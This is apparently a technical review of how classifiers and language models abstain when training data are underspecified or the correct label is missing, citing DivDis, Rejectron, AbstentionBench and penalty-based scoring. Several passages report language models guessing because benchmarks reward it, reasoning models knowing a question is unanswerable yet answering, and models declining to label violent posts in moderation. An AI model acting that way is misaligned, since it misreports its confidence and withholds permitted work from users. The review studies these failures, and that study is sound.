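Suppose every face labelled "happy" in a training set is smiling and has a red bar under it, and every face labelled "sad" is frowning and has a blue bar. A classifier trained on these pictures receives a smiling face with a blue bar. The right answer is "happy" if the labels describe expressions and "sad" if they describe bars. The training data fit both readings, so the system should refuse to label the picture until someone says which reading is right.

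A novelty score can miss this picture, because smiles and blue bars are both familiar. The bar alone is enough to get every training label right, so the network's features may record little about the expression. In that case, the picture has almost the same features as an ordinary sad face, and the system confidently labels it "sad". If the features do record both, Mahalanobis distance could detect the unusual combination, but it would also flag a large pale mole, whose label isn't in doubt.

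A more direct test is to look for another classifier that fits the training data equally well and gives the new picture a different label.

### Several rules for the same labels

A dataset is *underspecified* when several different rules fit it equally well. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of training photographs in which cows always stand on grass and camels on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both fit these photographs, but they give different labels to a cow in a desert. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, a thin tube used to treat it. A classifier trained on these X-rays can learn to detect the tube and then miss patients who have not been treated yet.

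Lee and colleagues define the *ε-optimal set* as the classifiers whose average loss on data like the training data is at most a small number ε. Testing these classifiers on held-out training photographs doesn't help to choose among them, since they all do well on such photographs. Ordinary training returns only one member of the set, usually one that relies on whichever feature is easiest to learn.

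### How DivDis works

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, searches for several members of the set that differ on new data. It needs labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the new conditions.

1. Build one network with several *heads*. A head is a final layer that turns the network's features into scores for the labels, so each head is a separate classifier.
2. Train every head to label the training examples correctly.
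3. At the same time, penalise each pair of heads for the *mutual information* between their predictions on the unlabelled inputs, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's.
4. Penalise any head whose overall proportions of labels on the new inputs are far from what the builder expects. Otherwise a head could satisfy step 3 by calling every new face "happy".
5. Rank the new inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, ask a person to label the few at the top, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

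Training minimises the sum

Σ (training loss) + λ₁ Σ (mutual information) + λ₂ Σ (difference in label proportions),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the two penalties. For heads that give labels a and b, the mutual information is

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the share of new inputs that receive that pair of labels. Suppose the four combinations of expression and bar are equally common among the new faces. Two heads that both use the bar always agree, and their mutual information is 1 bit. A head that always contradicts the bar also shares 1 bit with a head that follows it, because each answer still reveals the other. If one head uses the bar and the other uses the expression, all four pairs of answers are equally common and the mutual information is zero. The penalty therefore favours heads that use different features over heads that merely give opposite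 answers.

### What the experiments found

One test used pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In training, waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds on land, while the unlabelled pictures included all four combinations. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the combination each method handled worst. An ordinary network scored 7.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it had learned to classify birds by their background. DivDis with two heads and 16 labels scored 82.4%. With four labels, it did better than two methods that used 128 labels to adjust an ordinary network.

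In a sentence-comparison task where words such as "never" always accompanied contradictions in training, DivDis raised worst-group accuracy from 22.8% to 71.5%. It also reached 90.4% accuracy at detecting tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

On the chest X-rays, the AUROC for patients without a drain rose only from 0.717 to 0.737. The researchers had also chosen the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which a builder who didn't suspect the drains couldn't have done.

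These experiments measured the accuracy of the head that DivDis kept. They didn't measure how often a system would refuse if it withheld the label whenever the heads disagreed, or how many of those refusals would be useful.

### The HappyFaces benchmark

Aligned AI, a company that works on *concept extrapolation* (carrying a concept into conditions where its usual marks come apart), built a benchmark from the face problem. It replaces the coloured bar with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across the face. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes three sets of images:

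- labelled images, in which the word always matches the expression;
- unlabelled images, in which some words and expressions conflict;
- validation images, with equal numbers of all four combinations.

A program must produce two classifiers, one for words and one for expressions, without being told which unlabelled images conflict. A program that learned only to read the words would score 100% on words and 50% on expressions, so an average of 75% doesn't show that a program has learned both.

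The difficulty depends on the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled images in which word and expression conflict. Aligned AI reported that a method it had not yet published reached 92.5% accuracy at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 90.3% over mix rates from 0% to 30%. DivDis worked best at mix rates near 50%.

This happens because DivDis penalises mutual information between its heads. At a mix rate of 50%, a word classifier and an expression classifier share no information. At 10%, they agree on nine images in ten and share about 0.53 bits, so DivDis penalises the pair of classifiers it is meant to find. Training can reduce the penalty by pushing a head away from both rules.

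A commenter objected that the benchmark is mostly a problem of sorting images into four groups, two of which the labelled images then identify. The benchmark also specifies that there are two features to find. In use, nobody knows how many features there are, and conflicting cases may be much rarer than one in ten. Aligned AI says the eventual aim is to detect the conflict from a single image.

### The choice of unlabelled data

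In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method that penalises two classifiers for agreeing on any unlabelled input. They used pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and varied how often the digit and the vehicle conflicted. D-BAT did best when they conflicted in every unlabelled picture, and DivDis did best when they conflicted in half. A method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy under conditions other than its best ones.

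A clinic can't easily tell which method suits its data, because it would have to know which signs to compare before it could measure how often they conflict among its new patients.

The choice of network also mattered. On the bird pictures and on photographs of household objects, the second-best combination of network design and pretraining scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best, and no network was best on both. Training up to five classifiers instead of two didn't close the gap, even though Benoit and colleagues assumed someone would always pick the best classifier.

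### Agreement for the wrong reason

An ordinary ensemble does not reveal a shortcut that all its networks have learned. In the bird test, Lee and colleagues trained two networks separately and used labels to pick the better one, but it scored only 36.0% on the worst combination.

Resampling the training data doesn't solve this. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a system that trains many classifiers on resampled data and refuses when their votes are too evenly split. If 51 of 101 classifiers choose one label, training two more might reverse the result. The system catches labels that depend on which examples happened to be sampled. But every resample of the face pictures has the same match between bar and expression, so all 101 classifiers could label the smiling face with a blue bar "sad".

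*Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation* (2026) measured agreement among ten saved versions of a model on 7,749 ambiguous queries. All ten agreed on 18.4% of the queries, and 35.3% of those shared answers were wrong. Selecting the same number of answers by the model's confidence gave a lower error rate of 29.4%. On unambiguous queries, selecting by agreement worked better than selecting by confidence.

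Disagreement can be more useful when the models come from different sources. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) compared programs written by several language models, instead of several programs from one model. With a limit of 5% on the share of incorrect programs accepted, the share of correct programs accepted rose by between 49% and 172%, depending on the model. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) used models trained on partly unreliable labels to choose laboratory experiments likely to find enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. Using disagreement instead of confidence to decide which 20% of the experiments to skip improved the success rate by 10.7%. Neither result shows that disagreement would reveal a coincidence present in all the models' training data.

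### Which rivals should count

Searching harder for disagreement can make the system refuse too often. A sufficiently flexible network can fit the training data and still label new inputs in any way. For 100 new faces and two labels, there are about 10³⁰ possible labellings. If the system treated every one as a plausible meaning of the concept, it would refuse to classify anything except copies of its training examples.

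Making the rivals differ from one another doesn't ensure that any of them is right. Suppose four new faces are all happy, and seven classifiers label them as follows, with H for "happy" and S for "sad":

HHSS, HSHS, HSSH, SSHH, SHSH, SHHS, SSSS.

Any two of these classifiers agree on at most half the faces, and none labels more than half of them correctly. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n new inputs, 2n − 1 classifiers can disagree this much while all doing no better than guessing. Diversification therefore works only if the network already tends to learn plausible rules.

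One solution is to state in advance which rules are allowed. Suppose inputs are single numbers, and the builder assumes that the "happy" ones form one unbroken interval. If 4 and 6 are happy and 2 and 9 are sad, the interval must start between 2 and 4 and end between 6 and 9. Every allowed rule that fits these examples labels 5 happy and 10 sad, so the system can classify both. It should refuse to classify 3 and 8, because some of those rules label them happy and others label them sad.

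*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into an algorithm called Rejectron. It trains a classifier, then searches for another allowed classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees on many of the unlabelled new inputs. It refuses to classify the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier remains.

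Rejectron's guarantee limits the sum of its refusal rate on inputs like the training data and its error rate on new inputs. With high probability, this sum is at most roughly √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. The number d, called the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the allowed rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2. A more varied set of rules has a larger d and needs more data.

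The number of refusals among the new inputs has no fixed limit. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that the new data may be so different that no method can label much of it safely. Goldwasser and colleagues also assume that the correct rule is among those allowed and doesn't change after training. Their guarantee therefore covers a cow in a desert, which has a right answer that the training data don't reveal, but not a case where people still have to decide what the label means.

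*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) limits how quickly a head's *margin* for a label can change as the features change. The margin is the label's score minus the highest competing score. Suppose a labelled mole has a margin of at least 2, and margins can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. Every allowed head must then give the label "mole" to any input less than 2 units away, so the system can do the same. If margins could change twice as fast, the safe distance would fall to 1 unit and the system would refuse more often.

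Khosravani's proof guarantees that the allowed heads agree, but not that they are correct. All the heads use the same features, so if those features record the bar but not the expression, every head will give the smiling face with a blue bar the same label.

A builder can test a proposed limit by deliberately creating a coincidence in the training data. For example, the clinic could train a trial system only on large melanomas and small moles, then check whether it refuses to classify large moles. The limit excludes too many rivals if the system classifies them anyway, and too few if it refuses most small moles as well as large ones.

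### Diverse ensembles and refusal

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, tested diverse ensembles on ImageNet. Their method, SED, encourages networks to disagree on the training examples that are hardest to classify, and it doesn't need unlabelled data from new conditions. To score a new input, SED takes the highest probability any network gives each label and averages these values across all labels. The score is higher when the networks give high probability to different labels.

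The table compares ensembles of five networks with a single network. The AUROC columns show how well each method separated ordinary ImageNet photographs from two collections of unknown classes.

| Method and score | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC, iNaturalist | AUROC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, confidence | 85.4% | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Ordinary ensemble with varied training settings, average confidence | 85.5% | 0.969 | 0.923 |
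| DivDis, disagreement | 85.2% | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| SED, disagreement | 82.9% | 0.977 | 0.941 |

SED detected unknown classes best but lost 2.5 points of accuracy. DivDis detected them nearly as well on OpenImages and lost almost no accuracy. Varying the training settings alone gave part of the improvement. Another version of SED, chosen for detecting altered photographs of known classes, labelled only 1.0% of ordinary photographs correctly, because its five networks almost always gave five different labels. A builder could use such an ensemble only as a detector alongside a normal classifier.

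Diversity also improved accuracy in new conditions. Five SED networks together correctly labelled 48.7% of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, compared with 44.7% for a single network. But the refusal results in the table measure only how well the networks detect novelty, and an ensemble that recognises unlisted plants and animals may still miss a splintered concept.

### From disagreement to a decision

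Rival classifiers can have the same top label and still lead to different decisions. At the costs used earlier for the clinic, the system should answer "mole" when the probability of melanoma is below 0.04 and "melanoma" when it is above 0.60. If two classifiers estimate this probability as 0.70 and 0.90, both estimates justify answering "melanoma". If they estimate it as 0.02 and 0.30, a mole is more likely by both estimates, but only the first justifies answering "mole". A cautious system would answer only when all its classifiers support the same answer.

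A person's answer can settle more than one case. If someone labels the smiling face with a blue bar, the system can select the rule to use for every similar picture. Pathologists may disagree about the child's tumour, so the clinic should agree on a definition before using one pathologist's label to select a classifier.

The clinic's system might never flag that tumour. Rival classifiers can distinguish only signs that appear in their input, and a photograph doesn't show whether a tumour will spread, so classifiers trained on photographs alone could all label it "melanoma". To make disagreement possible, the clinic would need to add information related to the tumour's behaviour, such as its growth rate or genetic test results, and include children among the unlabelled cases.

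## Language models asked to choose from a fixed list

A bank that wants to send each customer's message to the right team could train a classifier on thousands of sorted messages. It could also give the list of categories to a *language model*, a large network that is trained on text and can follow written instructions, and ask it to choose one. Companies also use language models to moderate posts, and researchers use them to categorize documents. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes this kind of classification in business and science.

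A network trained only on moles and melanomas may have no features that distinguish Merkel cell carcinoma from either. A language model's training text covers far more kinds of complaint than any bank's list of categories, so the model can often describe a message that fits none of them. The builder needs to find out whether the model will report that no category fits when instructed to choose one.

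### Taking the right answer away

The usual test is to delete the correct option from a question and check whether the model still picks one of the others. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) did this with 1,000 messages to a bank and a list of 77 categories. With the full list, GPT-4o chose the right category for 69% of messages. When "none-of-them" replaced the right category, it chose that option for only 2%. In the same test on questions about children's stories, it chose "none-of-them" 80% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

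The bank result probably exaggerates the problem. Many of the 76 remaining categories overlap, so a similar one might be a reasonable choice, and the researchers didn't test people on those messages.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, avoided most of this difficulty by using 1,118 mathematics questions and removing those where another option might count as correct. They also separately analyzed the questions each model had answered correctly on every run, so that ignorance couldn't explain a failure. They then deleted the right option and told the model to abstain if no option was valid. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 19%, and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano 45%.

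A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model can detect when the right option is missing, because it may abstain just as often when that option is there. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 194 questions drawn from Arctic research papers. Each question had an option to abstain and came in two versions, one that listed the right answer and one that replaced it with another wrong answer. The table shows five of the eight models. Its "right" and "wrong" columns are approximations calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

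| Model | Right, answer on the list | Wrong, answer on the list | Abstained, answer on the list | Abstained, answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 19% | 41% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 2% |

Astra abstained most often when the right answer was missing, but it also abstained on 63% of questions when the right answer was available. It had chosen the right answer about 34% of the time. When that answer was replaced, abstentions rose by only 11 percentage points, and wrong answers rose by the other 23. Across all eight models, abstentions rose by an average of 5 points.

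Many of the abstentions in this test probably occurred because the model couldn't work out the answer, and so couldn't determine whether it was missing from the list. The questions may also contain errors, because other language models wrote and checked them and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

Language models are less likely to recognize that a list has no correct option when the wrong options are plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested three models on such lists. The models selected "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of lists when the other entries were drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset, but for only 7% to 37% when they were plausible wrong answers for cases from the European Court of Human Rights. When the lists for the court cases lacked that option, the models chose wrong answers with an average confidence of 83% to 87%. Image classifiers are also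 worse at detecting unknown classes that resemble known ones.

### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a wider range of questions that should not be answered directly. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 such questions. Some leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. Others have a false premise ("Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?"), depend on opinion, or ask about things nobody knows. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems.

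The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, averaged 71%, and GPT-4o averaged 69%. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 averaged 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 66% to 46% after such training, and Qwen 2.5 32B fell from 71% to 43%, an average drop of 24 points. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing a missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that abstention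 gets worse because the training rewards correct final answers to questions that always have one.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later evidence on reasoning is mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on instructions for robots, including some that referred to missing objects, and found that GPT 5.4 models abstained less with more reasoning effort. But in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), reasoning models chose "none of the above" for 56% of questions and other models for 30%, although it was correct for only 25%. The results may differ because training a model to produce an answer discourages it from withholding one, but not from choosing "none of the above" when that is a listed option.

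AbstentionBench doesn't include lists that lack the right label. The closest case is a question with a false premise, because asking which category a message belongs to assumes it belongs to one. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 53% of false-premise questions, compared with 79% of questions with unknown answers. The benchmark counts an answer with a clear caveat as an abstention, but a program that reads only the category from the model's reply would discard the caveat.

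### Refusing a label and refusing a request

Language models also refuse requests they treat as harmful, even when a label on the list fits. Suppose a moderation system asks a model to label a death threat, and "threat" is on the list. The model should give that label. If it declines because the text is violent, adding a category would not help, and the builder needs a different prompt or model.

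Kirichenko and colleagues left the safety questions out of one of their source datasets for this reason. A builder should likewise count safety refusals separately from misfits, for example by requiring a specific code for "no category fits" and treating any other non-answer as a processing failure. Otherwise the system could appear good at detecting misfits when it is only failing to classify violent posts, which moderators most need to see.

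### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess partly because tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, which is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

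*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes another explanation based on training from human ratings, since people tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence target t, stating it in the instructions, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. This is Chow's rule with a loss of 1 − t for refusing. Stating the target matters because a model can't set the right level of caution without information about the penalty.

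### When the list itself is wrong

In principle, the same scoring also applies when the correct category is missing from the list. Every label is then wrong, so p is zero and the model should abstain at any target above zero. But this works only if the model's confidence reflects the chance that the list is incomplete.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the right category is on the bank's list and, if it is, a 95% chance that the model chooses it. The probability that the model's answer is correct is then 0.6 × 0.95 = 57%, so the model should abstain if the target is 75%. A model that assumes the list is complete will use 95% instead and answer. The bank could prevent this by raising the target above 95%, but the model would then also refuse to classify many messages that do fit a category.

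Kim and Jung's experiment suggests that changing the penalty for wrong answers has little effect. They gave 4 points for a right answer and deducted 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one. On questions it had previously answered correctly, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 13% of the time at all three penalties. Telling the model that there might be no valid option had a much larger effect. With the penalty at 1 point, it reduced GPT-5-mini's error rate from 24% to 13% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 31% to 9%.

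But this was a weak test of high penalties. Because right answers earned 4 points, the three penalties correspond to confidence targets of only 11%, 20% and 33%. Kim and Jung cite an earlier test, RiskEval, in which models often failed to abstain even when penalties were high.

Both experiments changed only the instructions, while Kalai and colleagues want to change what developers optimise their models for. Training with penalties might work better, but some of the training questions would have to leave out the right option. Otherwise, a model could learn to follow the confidence target perfectly without learning to recognise when none of the options is right.

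The proposal also requires each answer to be definitely right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out hidden context, such as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobiles. Setting a confidence target does not determine which of two meanings a category name should have.

### Classifiers built to reject text

The bank could instead train a classifier for *open-set text classification*, or open-set recognition applied to written messages. A common test, CLINC150, has 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, along with requests that fit none of them. As with images, the basic method refuses a text if its features are farther than a set threshold from every known class. A builder can adjust that threshold directly, which is easier than changing how readily a language model refuses by rewording its instructions.

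Such a system can accept an unknown request, refuse a known one, or give a known request the wrong label. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) adapts a method from face recognition to estimate how likely the system is to have made any of these errors, so that a person can check the doubtful decisions. The method combines how close the text is to a boundary between classes with how unclear the text itself is.

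Erlygin and Zaytsev scored the method by removing the most doubtful decisions and measuring how much the rest improved. A score of 0 means this worked no better than removing decisions at random, and 1 means it removed every error first. With a threshold that let through 10% of out-of-scope requests, the combined method scored 0.73 on CLINC150, compared with 0.52 for the unclear-text signal alone and 0.15 for distance from the threshold alone. With a looser threshold that let through half of those requests, the combined method scored 0.60, barely above distance alone at 0.59. They tuned the combined method on data that included out-of-scope requests, so a bank would need to collect some of its own.

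### Giving the model a way out

A prompt should tell the language model that the list may be incomplete. Kim and Jung found that this worked better than telling the model to abstain when uncertain. The instruction to abstain reduced GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong choices only from 24% to 22% and increased GPT-4.1-mini's from 41% to 48%. A model can calculate a sum with high confidence and still need to reject every option because the correct answer isn't listed. It therefore makes sense to offer separate replies for "no category fits" and "the message doesn't give enough information", which also separates new kinds of cases from ambiguous ones.

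Printing the escape option among the answers also helps, but models then decline more questions that they could have answered from the list. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, gave eleven models groups of five questions about a passage, pooled all the options into one list and deleted two of the right answers. The instructions allowed the model to answer "none", but Qwen3-32B still answered 99% of the questions whose answers were missing. In an ordinary multiple-choice version with "none of these" printed under each question, it answered 52% of such questions, but it declined 11% of the answerable ones, up from zero. Ten of the eleven models declined more answerable questions in this version. The shorter lists may account for part of the difference between the versions.

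The wording of the escape option can also affect how often a model chooses it. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on five-option mathematics questions for which the escape option was always correct. The model chose it 32% of the time when it read "None of the above" and 17% when it read "Something else". With eleven options, the difference almost disappeared.

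Models may also choose an escape option just because it is there. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions lowered accuracy by 20 points on average, and adding random unrelated words instead had a similar effect. The effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions was small. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) found that some small models trained to imitate larger ones choose "Cannot be determined" even on tests where it is never right. A builder should therefore also test the escape option on messages that fit the list.

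Another suggestion is to have the model describe the message before it sees the categories, and then compare the description with the list. The evidence for this is indirect. When the 2024 tests removed the right answer to the story questions without mentioning "none-of-them", Claude 3 often wrote in the missing answer or rejected the list, and it handled 60% of the questions correctly. When "none-of-them" was one of the options, it handled only 50% correctly. GPT-4o did better with that option, handling 80% correctly compared with 41% without it. On the bank messages, both models almost always failed with or without the option.

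*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) let models choose "None of the above" and recommend something else. They did so in 40 of 136 responses, mostly by combining the listed options or adding conditions to them. In the bank, a reply like that would suggest that a message belongs to two categories, which needs a different fix from a missing category. The model did not write its description before seeing the options in either experiment, so a builder would have to test that order directly.

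Another useful check is to repeat the request with the categories in a different order and the escape option reworded. In the nuclear benchmark, when models could choose "None of the above" but still picked a listed option, 77% of their choices matched their most common earlier answer. Some of the other 23% may have differed only because of random variation between runs. A label that changes between versions of the request is a reason to have someone check the message, but a stable label is weaker evidence that the category fits. If the right category is missing from the list, the model could choose a similar one every time.

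## Setting the threshold and testing the system

After choosing a novelty score, or giving a language model a reply for "no category fits", the builder still has to decide how readily the system should refuse. The builder can use examples of the known classes to measure how often the system refuses inputs it should label. Measuring how often it labels inputs it should refuse requires examples of unknown classes, which the builder by definition doesn't have. The usual solution is to hold back some of the known classes, build the system without them, and then use them as stand-ins for the unknown ones.

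### Holding back whole classes

In the skin clinic, the procedure could go like this:

1. Divide the unlisted diagnoses in the records into two groups, one for tuning and one for the final test, with no diagnosis in both.
2. Divide the photographs of moles and melanomas into three parts, for training, for setting the threshold and for the final test. Keep all of a patient's photographs in the same part.
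3. Train the classifier, then use the tuning diagnoses to choose a novelty score and its settings.
4. Fix the coverage the clinic needs, say 95%, and set the threshold on the photographs kept for that purpose. With 1,000 of them, the threshold is the 950th lowest novelty score.
5. Run the finished system once on the final test. The moles and melanomas give its coverage and error rate, and the test diagnoses give its miss rate.

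The threshold needs to be set on photographs the network did not train on, because a network usually gives lower novelty scores to its training examples. A threshold based on those lower scores would be too strict, and the system would refuse more than 5% of new moles and melanomas. With 1,000 fresh photographs, the share of new moles and melanomas the system accepts will typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of the 95% target.

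A builder with no unlisted cases to test on can hold back known classes instead. With eight diagnoses, the builder trains the system on seven, tests it on the eighth, and repeats this for each of the others.

Guha Roy and colleagues followed a similar plan with their 199 rare skin conditions. They used 68 to train an "other" class, 66 to choose settings and 65 for the final test, with a similar mix of medical risk and skin types in each set. On the test conditions, using the highest class probability gave an AUROC of 0.721, a single "other" class gave 0.756, and the best group of five networks gave 0.830. Training on a wider variety of rare conditions also helped, raising the AUROC of one method from 0.731 with 17 conditions to 0.794 with all 68. They point out that the test may be too harsh, since some real patients will have rare conditions that were in the training data.

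Some of the test classes should be close to the known ones and others far from them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard set of tests for image classifiers, reports results for near and far classes separately. For a classifier of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, bottles and apples are near because they are also objects, while digits and textures are far. The clinic might count Merkel cell carcinoma as near and eczema as far. An average over both groups would depend mostly on how many of each the builder collected.

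Stand-ins can also contain known classes by mistake. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one collection because their subjects overlapped with the known classes. If such images stay in, the test counts a correct label as a failure to refuse. Zhang and colleagues also ran harder tests that add altered pictures of known classes, such as blurred ones, which the system should still label. All the methods they tried performed much worse on these tests.

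None of these tests covers a splintered concept, because holding back a class only tests how the system handles something new. To test for one, the builder can deliberately make two properties coincide in the training data, as in the trial with large melanomas and small moles.

### Why the final test needs different classes

A system tuned and tested on the same stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs can do well by learning what those stand-ins look like. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) measured this effect in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. They trained networks to tell one collection of images from another, and the networks were almost perfect on new images from the same two collections. When the unfamiliar images came from a third collection, average accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. The two-collection test exaggerated results most for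 the methods with the most freedom to adjust to the stand-ins.

According to Zhang and colleagues, several early papers made this mistake by choosing their detectors' settings on the test images. An earlier version of their benchmark let the same classes appear among the training outliers and the test unknowns, which turned the task into ordinary classification. A builder can make the same mistake gradually, by changing a setting after seeing the test result and running the test again. After a few rounds, the builder has tuned the system on the test diagnoses and needs new ones to test it.

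Stand-ins may not be necessary for tuning. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that detectors tuned only on known classes were generally about as good as those tuned on stand-ins, and sometimes better. Complex detectors benefited most from tuning without stand-ins, possibly because they can overfit to artificial ones such as random noise. A clinic with only a handful of unlisted diagnoses could therefore reasonably save them all for the final test.

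The number of held-back classes matters more than the number of photographs. A thousand photographs of one rare disease show only how the system handles that disease, and the next unlisted disease may look different. Reporting the miss rate for each held-back disease is useful because an average of 40% could mean that the system misses every case of two diseases in five.

If the clinic fixes the error rate instead of the coverage, the threshold needs a safety margin. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which concerns programs that identify molecules, sets its threshold with a guarantee like the one Geifman and El-Yaniv used. The researchers then check on separate data that the error stays below the target, and report the remaining coverage. Low targets require a lot of data. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2% takes about 150 cases that the system labels,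 even if it labels all of them correctly.

### What each measure leaves out

Four measures appear in most reports of such tests, and none of them covers everything a clinic needs to know.

| Measure | What it measures | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How well the score separates known inputs from unknown ones, over all thresholds | Whether the labels are right, and which threshold the system will use |
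| Miss rate at 95% coverage | The share of unknown inputs that get a label when 95% of known ones do | Whether the labels are right, and results at any other coverage |
| Risk-coverage curve | The error rate among labelled known inputs at each level of coverage | Unknown classes, unless the tester adds them as errors |
| OSCR | The share of labelled known inputs with the right label, at each miss rate | How many known inputs the system refuses |

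The OSCR entry uses Franc and colleagues' definition. Other versions divide by all known inputs, including the refused ones, so they do count needless refusals.

Published miss rates can also be hard to compare because papers define "positive" differently. Many papers report the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", which is the miss rate at 95% coverage if "positive" means known. Zhang and colleagues treat unknown inputs as positive, so their figure is the share of known inputs refused when the system catches 95% of unknown ones. The two figures can differ widely. Suppose novelty scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for known inputs, and one centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 2 for unknown inputs. The figure is then 43% under the first definition and 90% under the second.

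Franc and colleagues' synthetic example, which requires at least 70% coverage and a miss rate of at most 20%, also shows how badly the measures can conflict. The four methods below use the same classifier and differ only in how they combine the conditional risk with the likelihood ratio.

| Basis for refusing | Error rate within the limits | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio alone | 15.7% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
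| Both, with a fixed weight | 14.3% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Conditional risk alone | cannot meet them | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Both, with the weight chosen to suit the goal | 13.3% | 0.88 | 0.86 |

AUROC and OSCR rank the three methods in the upper rows in exactly opposite orders. The method with the best OSCR can't do the job at all, and the one with the best AUROC makes more errors than the third method, which is a compromise between them. The method in the bottom row has the lowest error rate, as expected from the optimal two-part rule, but its AUROC and OSCR are a little misleading because they come from different weights, and no single setting achieves both.

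The conflict also appears with real images. Franc and colleagues ran six comparisons of single-score methods, and the method with the best AUROC never had the best OSCR. They propose stating the required coverage and the highest acceptable miss rate, then reporting either the error rate within those limits or that the method can't meet them. This requires someone to choose the limits, but a clinic has to do that anyway before it can use the system.

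*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) shows that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to the most confident errors. Suppose a system makes one mistake in 1,000 labels. If that mistake ranks 500th in confidence, it affects only the part of the curve where coverage is at least half. If it ranks first, the error rate is 100% when the system labels one input, 50% when it labels two, and so on, and the area is almost eleven times as large. The paper proposes dividing the number of errors by the number of all inputs, not just the labelled ones. Moving the mistake from 500th to first then only doubles the area.

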